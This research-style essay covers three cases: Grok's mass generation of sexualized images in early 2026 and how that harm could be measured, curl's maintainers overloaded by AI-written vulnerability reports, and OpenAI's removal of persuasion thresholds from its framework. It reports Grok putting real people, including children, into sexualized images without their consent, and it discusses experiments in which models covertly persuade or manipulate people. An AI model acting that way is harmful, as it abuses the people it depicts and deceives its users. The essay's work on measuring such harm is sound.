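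*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Wider access and Musk's publicity were the likely causes of this increase of about fourteenfold. A test of the worst image Grok could make would probably have had the same result on December 30 as on January 2.

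On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X said nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualized images when users said outright that the person had not consented.

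The episode is a fair test of the argument that developers can watch for smaller harms after release and block them. The company cut the volume faster than most regulation would have, but millions of images were already public by then. The restrictions protected people whom users had not yet targeted and did much less for those they had. As of January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children that researchers had found in one sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

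### How many images there were

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days, and an AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the scaled-up total as 3,002,712. The sample also contained 101 sexualized images that probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000 such images over the 11 days.

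The larger figure should be within about 1% of what a full count with the same tool would give. The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so a full count could plausibly give anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000.

The definition matters much more, because the Center counted images of any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, as well as images showing sexual poses or sexual fluids. Engadget points out that the Center did not look at the prompts, so it could not tell edited photographs of real women from pictures of people who don't exist. Three million is therefore an estimate of all sexualized images. The number made without someone's consent must be lower, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

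The New York Times team made its own estimate, using one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether the images were sexual. It then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed* for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, made a third estimate, which covers the week the surge began.

| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
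| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec. 29 to Jan. 8 | 20,000 | Sexualized people of any age or sex | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| New York Times | Dec. 31 to Jan. 8 | 525,000 | Sexualized women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | Dec. 25 to Jan. 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53%, no total |

In Bouchaud's sample, 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times the Center's share for children. The 2% includes young people whatever they were wearing, so the two figures don't conflict.

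Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* quotes a much lower figure from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content. Copyleaks saw roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on December 31, while the Center's total averages about 190 a minute. But Copyleaks was watching only part of the output and counted only images it took to be nonconsensual.

Grok's output was far larger than that of older sources. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan message board where people request fake nudes, collected 80,366 posts with images or videos over 41 days, or about 2,000 a day. Grok averaged about 270,000 sexualized images a day, more than a hundred times that number. These counts don't measure relative harm, which also depends on what the images show and who sees them. Many of Grok's pictures showed swimwear rather than the explicit nudes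 shared on the 4chan board, so the harm per image was probably lower, but Grok posted them where the victim's friends and colleagues might see them.

### Whether xAI's framework applied

No threshold in xAI's risk framework covered sexualized images. The February 2025 draft concerned only mass deaths and billion-dollar damage. The version xAI adopted that August added that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty.

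California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, in the middle of the surge, but its thresholds didn't cover the images either.

Unlike mass fraud, this misuse would have been easy to test for before release. xAI already measured how often its models refused dangerous requests. It could have given Grok photographs of a few hundred consenting adults, asked it to undress them, and recorded how often it complied. Such a test can't predict volume, but frequent misuse is foreseeable if a model nearly always complies and anyone on a huge social network can use it. The framework missed this harm mainly because the harm fell outside its scope, and only secondarily because volume is hard to measure.

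### Legal consequences by December 2026

Governments turned to other laws. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok for a few days or weeks, starting in January. By March, Irish police had opened 244 investigations, roughly half of them about sexual images of children. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had broken the country's privacy law, and the European Union opened proceedings against X.

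Ofcom, the British media regulator, began investigating X on January 12. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse. It has made no finding yet. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Virginia accuses them of leaving out standard safeguards to attract users and of misleading the public about later fixes. Rankin also reports that xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The company says it also acts against their accounts and notifies the police.

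Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation and will have to prove the number of violations at trial. Unlike the thresholds in SB 53, this kind of penalty grows with volume, and 400,000 violations would come to $1 billion. But the law Virginia is suing under forbids deceiving consumers, so the number of violations may not match the number of images or victims. The amount also doesn't measure the harm to the person in an image, because legislators set such penalties to deter companies.

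### Surveys and hotline reports

Researchers could measure harm better by asking a large sample of people whether anyone has made or shared sexual images of them without consent. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people by Umbach and colleagues, in which 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse in their lives. The share was 33% among people under 35 and 38.5% among LGBTQ+ respondents. Much of this abuse did not involve AI, such as former partners leaking real photographs. When Umbach and colleagues asked specifically about deepfake pornography in a 2024 study, the share was 2.2%.

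UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, reported in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims of sexual deepfakes in the previous year. In some of those countries, 1 in 25 children were victims.

Surveys can undercount or overcount victims. People can't report an image they don't know about, and some won't admit to one they have seen. But when the true share of victims is small, even a few careless answers can greatly inflate the estimate. If 2% of people are victims and another 1% mistakenly say they are, the survey overstates the share by half.

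The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes sexual images of children, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Much of that rise is probably real, because convincing video had only recently become easy to make. Reports involving generative AI to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, also rose, from 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025, but that increase mostly reflects scanning by Amazon. The company submitted the great majority of the 2025 reports after finding abuse images in material gathered for training AI.

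The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that there are no comprehensive and reliable statistics on how often fake content causes harm or how severe the harm is. It finds strong evidence that victims suffer, but most of that evidence comes from incident databases rather than population studies. It also notes that a fake can cause harm even when everyone knows it is fake, so counting only the cases in which someone was deceived would miss some of the harm.

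### Putting a price on lost quality of life

Given an estimate of the number of victims, economists have a standard way to value their distress. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses it to estimate the cost of crime:

Emotional cost per victim = chance of suffering the harm × share of quality of life lost × duration in years × value of a year in full health

The British Treasury values a year in full health at about £70,000. The Home Office then adds costs such as medical care, lost work, police time and the courts. Its 2018 estimates, in 2015–16 prices, were £39,360 for a rape, £3.2 million for a homicide and £6,520 for "other sexual offences", a category that includes indecent exposure and unwanted touching. They included no figure for a fake sexual image, so anyone who wants one has to use the figure for a similar crime or choose values for the formula.

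The British government took a similar approach in its impact assessment for the Online Safety Act, the law under which Ofcom is investigating X. It put a monetary value on several online harms, including cyberstalking, and then asked how much they would have to fall to cover the cost of complying with the law. That reduction is easier to estimate than how much harm the law will prevent.

As an example, the table multiplies UNICEF's figure of 1.2 million children by four possible costs per child. The first three rows assume that every child suffers the stated loss.

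| Assumption | Cost per child | Total for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of quality of life lost for a month | £292 | £350 million |
| 10% lost for three months | £1,750 | £2.1 billion |
| 20% lost for a year | £14,000 | £16.8 billion |
| Home Office cost of "other sexual offences" | £6,520 | £7.8 billion |

The highest total is 48 times the lowest, and none of the assumptions is absurd. Some children may shrug off a crude fake that a classmate deletes the same day, while others change schools. The average harm depends on how many children are in each group, which the UNICEF figure doesn't show.

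California's $1 billion threshold is roughly £750 million. The total reaches it if the harm to each child is valued at £625, equivalent to losing 10% of one's quality of life for about a month. That is a modest assumption, so the yearly harm more likely than not exceeds the threshold. But the total covers every tool that people used in 11 countries, and some of the harm would have happened without any one of them. It also applies British monetary values to countries that are mostly poorer.

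The same calculation for Grok also needs the share of images that showed real people without their consent and the number of images per person. If half of the three million images did, with five per person, there were 300,000 victims, and at £6,520 per victim the harm would be about £2 billion. If a tenth did, with 20 per person, there were 15,000 victims and the harm would be about £98 million. The company could easily narrow this range by checking a random sample of the prompts in its logs.

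Harassment is harder to count because English law defines it as a course of conduct, so one man who sends a woman 500 abusive images commits one offence. Multiplying the cost of an offence by 500 would greatly exaggerate the harm, but counting a single offence would treat 500 images as no worse than two. On X, the abuse often came from many strangers. Indicator describes users who had Grok put a bikini on the corpse of a woman killed by an immigration agent, and a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. If 500 people each request one such image of the same woman, she has certainly been harassed, even though perhaps none of them has committed the offence. Measuring that harm requires counting the images by victim.

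### The objection to adding up

Many people would object to adding up harm this way, because a total conceals who bears it. The £7.8 billion in the table is about £115 for every resident of Britain, which would be an annoyance if the harm were spread evenly, but it falls on 1.2 million children. The harm from Grok was also very uneven. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women.

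Pricing harms also suggests that it is acceptable to trade them against other things. By the Home Office's figures, a homicide costs as much as about 490 "other sexual offences", but few people would accept that trade. A cost-benefit test might even weigh the enjoyment of the users who requested the images, or the subscriptions they bought, against the distress of the women in them. If people have a right not to appear in fake pornography, no amount of enjoyment should outweigh that right.

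The usual reply is that declining to put a price on dignity doesn't protect it, because a harm nobody counts tends to get a weight of zero. SB 53's measure of catastrophe counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so three million sexualized images add nothing to it. GovAI's $500 billion estimate for cybercrime likewise leaves out victims' distress.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what the number is for. A government doesn't need to know the total cost of sexual images of children to decide to ban them, but how much it spends on enforcing the ban should depend on the scale of the problem. Putting a price on the harm is useful for setting that budget, and the Home Office's method at least values a year of life equally for poor and rich victims.

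A safety threshold can count harm without putting a dollar value on it. SB 53 already counts people as well as dollars, and a developer could likewise limit how many people its users may depict sexually without consent before it must restrict the tool. It could count children separately, with a limit of zero. Someone would still have to decide how severe an image must be to count. But Grok made an average of 190 sexualized images a minute, so even if only one in a hundred showed a real person without consent, there would have been more than 100 such images in the first hour.

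## The curl bug bounty and the overloading of defenders

Multiplying the number of incidents by the harm of each one assumes that the thousandth incident does as much harm as the first. This is roughly true for scams, but not when every incident takes up the time of the same few people. In 2025, the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, had this problem when people sent them many false security reports written by AI. They stopped paying for reports at the start of 2026. The reports have since become much more accurate, but so many arrive that the maintainers have more work than before.

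### Why curl stopped paying for reports

Curl is open-source software, so anyone can inspect, use and help improve it. It runs in an estimated 30 billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. In 2019 the project began offering a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a vulnerability (a flaw that attackers could exploit). By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

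In earlier years, about one report in six was genuine, but in the first half of 2025 only about 5% were, and about 20% of all submissions were what Stenberg calls AI slop. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, recounts one of Stenberg's favorite examples. The sender included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugging tool, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the output was fake.

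Each report took three or four members of the seven-person security team between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. About two reports arrived each week, and the ones that described no vulnerability took roughly 150 to 1,200 hours a year. At $100 an hour, that is $15,000 to $120,000, which is negligible compared with the losses from fraud. But Stenberg was the only team member who worked on curl full time. A team member with three hours a week for the project could lose all of them to one false report, and eight reports arrived in a single week that summer.

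Stenberg first tried to discourage the senders. He added a question about AI to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting that they had used it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He came to think the main attraction was money, since the bounty paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. The average reward was about $1,100, so at a 5% success rate the average submission earned about $55, and a sender could produce one using AI with almost no effort. The project closed the bounty on February 1, 2026.

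### Better reports and more work

Reports fell substantially in the first weeks after the bounty ended, according to Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026). But he could not tell whether this was because curl had stopped paying for reports or because it had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub, where the project keeps its code. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne in March. The number of reports then rose again, although curl still paid no reward, and most of them were now good.

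| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| April 2026 | About 8 a week | 15–16% |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | Not stated |
| Third week of November 2026 | 8 | None |

Between the first two rows, genuine vulnerabilities rose from about one every ten weeks to more than one a week, but reports that did not describe a vulnerability also rose, from about two a week to seven. Many of these were still useful, because about 43% of the reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs. By mid-November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years.

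Ending the bounty probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. When Stenberg asked other open-source projects whether they saw the same trend, more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). The poll was informal, but a change at one project could hardly have affected so many others. Better AI tools are a more likely cause. By October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), false reports were practically gone and every report of the previous few months had involved AI.

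A test of peak hacking capability would have been a poor guide to the original harm, the false reports. People produced them using models that were bad at finding vulnerabilities and would have scored poorly on such a test. The false reports disappeared as the models got better at hacking.

Good reports also take longer to handle. A maintainer can dismiss a report about an invented function fairly quickly, but has to reproduce a real flaw, judge how serious it is, fix it, find out which versions contain it and write a public advisory. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg put the work at hours to days per issue.

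### How a queue behaves near its limit

Suppose that a team can settle 100 reports a week. The simplest queueing model assumes that reports arrive at random around a steady average, that the time each one needs also varies at random, and that the team takes them one at a time. The average time from a report's arrival to its settlement is then:

Average time in weeks = 1 / (100 − arrivals per week)

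| Arrivals per week | Average time to settle a report | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4 hours | 1 |
| 80 | 8.4 hours | 4 |
| 95 | 34 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 7 days | 99 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by 10 a week |

Going from 80 to 99 reports a week increases arrivals by about a quarter but makes the average time twenty times as long. The team cannot save the spare hours of a quiet day for a busy one, and with little spare capacity it needs a long time to clear the backlog from each busy day. So the harm from one more report depends on how many others arrive. An 81st report each week adds about a quarter of a report to the average backlog, whereas a 99th adds 50. If 20 people each send one false report a week to a team that already gets 79 genuine ones, any one of them alone would do little damage, but together they make the people with genuine reports wait about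 twenty times as long.

These are long-run averages. At 99 arrivals a week, the backlog would take years to build up to its average level, so a team would have time to notice and react. Above 100, the backlog starts growing at once and keeps growing. Ten weeks at 110 arrivals would leave about 100 reports waiting, and if arrivals then dropped to 80, the team would need another five weeks to clear them.

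Stenberg described the same problem in May 2026, when curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the backlog grew unless the team handled reports about as fast as they came in. The team mostly kept up by working more. Stenberg, who typically spends about 50 hours a week on curl, was working more than ever and spending almost all his days on reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours. A model with a fixed capacity doesn't account for the evenings and other work the maintainers gave up to keep the queue short.

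There is little evidence that false reports caused long delays in 2025. That September, Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that someone on the team usually replied within an hour and that an assessment took from hours to several days. The harm at that stage was mostly exhaustion. Signs of a backlog came later, after Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once on November 5, 2026. The team took more than a week to assess them and had not fixed 11 of the bugs by November 18. When 25 more arrived in early December, the team put off all of them until after its next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 5.

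### When a reader closes the channel

A queueing model assumes that the team keeps reading. But the readers can also give up. It makes sense to keep a channel open only while:

Share of messages that are genuine × value of a genuine message > cost of checking one message

When the share of genuine messages falls from one in six to one in twenty, readers have to check 20 messages instead of six to find a genuine one. Each report to curl took 1.5 to 12 hours to check, so the time needed to find one vulnerability rose from 9–72 hours to 30–240 hours. If finding a genuine message takes more time than it is worth, readers are better off closing the channel, and honest senders lose it too.

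Curl didn't quite follow this pattern. When false reports were at their worst, the maintainers stopped paying bounties but kept reading reports. That fits the formula, because even 240 hours is little time to spend to find a serious flaw in software with billions of installations. They closed the channel only in July 2026, after the share of genuine reports had recovered. For a month, only customers with paid support contracts could report a vulnerability to curl, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026).

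The other two terms had changed. An extra hour of checking is a greater burden when people are already tired and neglecting other work. The value of a typical report had also fallen. Curl's maintainers rate vulnerabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and by May 2026 they had published nothing above medium since October 2023. Many of the newer findings depend on combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, the team confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found only four to be wrong altogether. Stenberg nevertheless wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial, which shows that a reporting channel can fail even when nearly all the reports are accurate.

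Curl can hardly stop accepting security reports for good. Anthropic has also found a high-severity vulnerability, and it would be reckless to risk missing the next one. The maintainers can't safely dismiss minor vulnerabilities either. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that each confirmed vulnerability gets an entry in CVE, an international catalogue, and that if curl refuses to list a genuine flaw, the finder can appeal and someone else will list it.

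The closure went better than either model would predict. At June's rate, more than 30 reports would have arrived during July, and the maintainers feared that finders would send them all in August, but only seven came in its first week. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes the month-long closure as possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed proposed features and worked on neglected code. Nobody had to make an emergency CVE entry, and no worried company bought a support contract. The closure appears to have done little harm, although Stenberg could not yet rule out that attackers had benefited.

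### Code contributions, hotlines and other channels

Open-source projects also depend on code from outside contributors. Anyone can propose a change by opening what GitHub calls a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares the effect of AI on this process to a denial-of-service attack, which sends a website so many requests that it can't serve real visitors. One contributor to the discussions it analyzes complains of searching through masses of nonsensical proposals for the handful from genuine newcomers. Another says that rejecting AI-written changes takes longer than writing the code oneself. If so, reading such proposals wastes a maintainer's time even when they are all good, unless the sender becomes a useful colleague. These complaints come from people who felt strongly enough to write about the problem, so they don't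 show how common it is.

Curl's experience with code contributions has been more encouraging. In October 2026, after a steep rise in AI-assisted proposals of uneven quality, the project limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. A month later, it had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, more than in any previous year, and five newcomers had each contributed at least ten accepted changes. Stenberg thinks AI gives many of the newcomers the help and confidence they need. They take up some of his time, but they also fix bugs that he would otherwise have to fix.

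Arrival counts alone can't show whether other institutions are overloaded. AI-related reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material jumped sharply in 2025, but most came from Amazon, and analysts may be able to sort a million similar reports from one company much faster than a million from separate people. Reports from a single source may still need individual handling, however. Anthropic's findings reached curl in a single archive, and Stenberg still had to file all 45 individually. To judge the strain on the clearing house, we would need to know how many reports its analysts can process and how long a report about a child in immediate danger waits before an analyst reads it.

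The two kinds of failure should also appear in different institutions. A court cannot refuse to hear cases just because AI has made them easy to file, so a flood of filings would lengthen everyone's wait. A bank that identifies customers by voice can drop the check if criminals can imitate those voices well enough, but its honest customers then lose a convenient way to prove who they are.

### What restores capacity

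Measures that try to recognize bad senders have worked poorly for curl. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) lists submission forms, detection of AI-written text and reputation scores among those that failed. Detecting AI no longer separates bad reports from good ones, since the good ones involve it too. Stenberg has asked for limits on how many reports one account can send and a minimum age for accounts, which would at least slow down senders who come back under a new name.

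A refundable fee could have changed the incentives under the old bounty. If senders had paid $100 for each report and got it back when the report was genuine, those with a 5% success rate would have lost an average of $40 per report, because the expected reward of $55 would not have covered the expected loss of $95. Someone who was right half the time would still have gained an average of $500 per report. Stenberg considered the idea in 2025 but thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money. Now that curl pays nothing, a fee would mainly punish volunteers for honest mistakes.

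The maintainers have had more success with AI tools of their own. In the eight to ten months before May 2026, AI scanners led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, including perhaps a dozen published vulnerabilities. Scanning reduces the number of future reports because nobody can report a flaw that the team has already fixed. It's unclear how soon the scanners will run out of flaws to find. In late August, scans with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI found nothing more in curl. Within days, the security company AISLE had sent 29 reports, six of which led to new CVE entries, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). AISLE sells the tool it used, but its findings at least show that code can still have flaws when one scanner finds none.

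AI has been less useful for deciding which reports matter, which is much of the work. Anthropic's scanner classed 45 findings as vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only five. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of open-source bug reports, found that maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated examples meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5.1% of other examples. Maintainers increasingly use AI to investigate code and suggest fixes, but somebody still has to check its work.

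Since October 26, curl has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users get the fix. But it spreads the work over more people. In the formula, the team is raising its limit of 100 rather than trying to reduce arrivals.

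### Signs that the harm has become systemic

This kind of harm becomes systemic when the extra messages damage the reporting channel itself, and so hurt people who neither sent nor received the bad ones. The clearest early sign would be that the wait for genuine reports grows faster than the number of incoming reports. Fatigue among maintainers is a weaker sign, because tired maintainers may still be preventing delays for everyone else. It would be more serious if people with genuine reports stopped sending them, or if criminals attacked users through a flaw described in a report that nobody had yet read.

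By these standards, curl is badly strained, but there is no evidence so far that its users have suffered. But *Copilot or Culprit?* notes that HackerOne and Google have also suspended some of their channels for vulnerability reports under pressure from AI-assisted submissions. If many projects closed their channels at once, someone who found a serious flaw would have nowhere to report it, and the results of one project's month-long pause would no longer be a reliable way to predict the harm.

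An AI company could not detect this from its own account logs, because asking a model to look for bugs in public code is an ordinary request. The evidence is in the dates when projects receive reports and when maintainers settle them. Projects that already publish their reports could also publish these waiting times, separately for genuine and false reports.

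## OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its thresholds

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had persuasion thresholds that could have stopped the release of a model. In April 2025 the company removed them and left harmful persuasion, which ranges from covert propaganda to scams, to its rules for customers, its guidelines for model behavior, and the staff who investigate misuse. It now relies largely on monitoring how customers use its models. A company is more likely to notice in its logs that a customer is having a model write hundreds of deceptive messages than that a customer is looking for bugs to exploit, because looking for bugs is an ordinary request.

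### The 2023 thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models that act autonomously. For persuasion, the company considered cost as well as ability. Strong forms of persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, usually take a lot of human effort, whereas a model can produce anything up to its level of skill for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore rated each model by the most persuasive human content it could match.

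| Level | What the model can match | Could OpenAI release it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Yes |
| Medium | An op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person | Yes |
| High | A "country-wide change agent", presumably someone with the influence of a national leader | No |
| Critical | Persuasion that could make almost anyone act against their own interest | No, and development would have to stop |

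The limits applied to a model's rating after OpenAI had added safeguards.

OpenAI's explanation of the Medium level comes close to describing mass fraud. A model at that level would significantly aid typical scams and phishing, with an effect like "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". This is the labor-cost argument again. But OpenAI could still release a Medium model, because it considered volume in its reasoning but used only peak ability to set the level that would block a release. The 2025 revision therefore removed less protection against scams than it might seem, since the old thresholds would not have held back a model just for making ordinary scams cheap.

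OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rates GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024, "borderline medium" for persuasion and low in the other three categories. DT Next's *Latest AI model poses 'medium risk' for political persuasion via text* reports that OpenAI set the cut-offs before the test, and that GPT-4o's text only just reached Medium for changing political opinions, while its voice stayed at Low. A Low or Medium rating would have allowed the release.

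### OpenAI's reasons and the replacements

In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company says persuasion doesn't fit these criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

Whether persuasion could return to the framework depends on which criterion led OpenAI to remove it. If persuasion wasn't severe enough, evidence of greater harm should bring it back, and if it wasn't measurable, better tests should. But if OpenAI removed it because its harm builds up slowly and people can repair it, no amount of that kind of harm would qualify.

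OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, names three tools that replace the thresholds. The first is the Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior, which prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. The second is a restriction on using them for political campaigning or lobbying. The third is its investigation of misuse, including finding and disrupting influence operations. The framework itself also lists research on how models affect users emotionally, and support for technical standards and state laws that would help people tell where content came from.

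Most of these tools are about politics. The 2023 category also covered scams and included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). In the announcement, scams fall only under the general heading of misuse. The revised framework mentions social engineering, but in connection with models that carry out attacks without human direction.

OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the revision's new Research Categories instead of removing it. These categories cover abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet all five criteria, and the company moved nuclear and radiological weapons there. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing rules on development and use. OpenAI's own explanation includes both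 approaches.

The protection OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives depends on how well models follow it, and OpenAI acknowledges in the document that its models do not yet fully do so. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had about 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. Several leading models could substantially raise people's belief in the theory but, encouragingly, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to try. Such refusals protect people from the day a model is released, and a company can train a model to refuse in this way without having a threshold for persuasion.

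### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its thresholds, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm at severe scale. That version was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

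Like Google's cyber threshold, this one refers to expected harm, but it isn't limited to "high impact" cases. A model that manipulated many people into giving up modest sums might therefore qualify, if Google counted decisions about money as a high-stakes context. Google gives no figure for severe scale, so outsiders can't tell how many victims would be enough to meet the threshold.

Google tests each new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. If the model has reached the threshold, the company has to develop safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks, and test how robust they are. It then writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal review body must approve before the model is released. The review may consider how widely Google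 plans to release the model and how often people have misused similar ones, both of which bear on N. But Google considers these factors only once the model's ability has reached the threshold.

Google DeepMind (2026) measures that ability with randomized experiments. Some participants talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, some talk to a model with less explicit instructions to do so, and some get no AI. The researchers compare participants' attitudes before and after, and examine their behavior as well as their stated beliefs. They also record how readily the model uses manipulative tactics.

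Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of the model because it expects harm from manipulation to come relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. In the April 2026 version, Google also added a lower tier for harm that is "significant" but less than severe. This tier covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and models that might escape human control, but not yet manipulation. Extending it to manipulation might catch harms that are individually small.

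### Later evidence on AI persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of AI's persuasive ability. It reports four experiments with almost 19,000 text conversations, mostly about British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

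On OpenAI's old scale, that performance is well above Medium, which meant being as persuasive as a conversation with a typical person. It is hard to say whether it reaches High, because a model that is more persuasive than a champion debater in a 14-minute chat may still be unable to change a country. If the category still existed, OpenAI would have had to decide this before releasing its recent models, because a High rating would have blocked their release unless safeguards lowered it.

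AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. This is a problem for enforcement after release, because people who don't know they have been misled won't complain.

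In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21p, and talking to a canvasser who had worked for a fundraising firm raised it by 7p.

The effects faded, however. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

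A second study suggests that persuasion is also much weaker when nobody has agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted answers to a yes-or-no policy question by about 1 percentage point, which is hard to tell from zero in a study of this size. Other participants used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted answers by 21 points.

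Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, note that to be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. This distinction helps explain the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to receive the arguments, so they mainly measured acceptance. In the covert experiment, the policy had to come up in ordinary use, and many people may have heard few arguments or none. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the persuasive power seen in experiments has carried over to the real world, but private conversations leave little public evidence either way.

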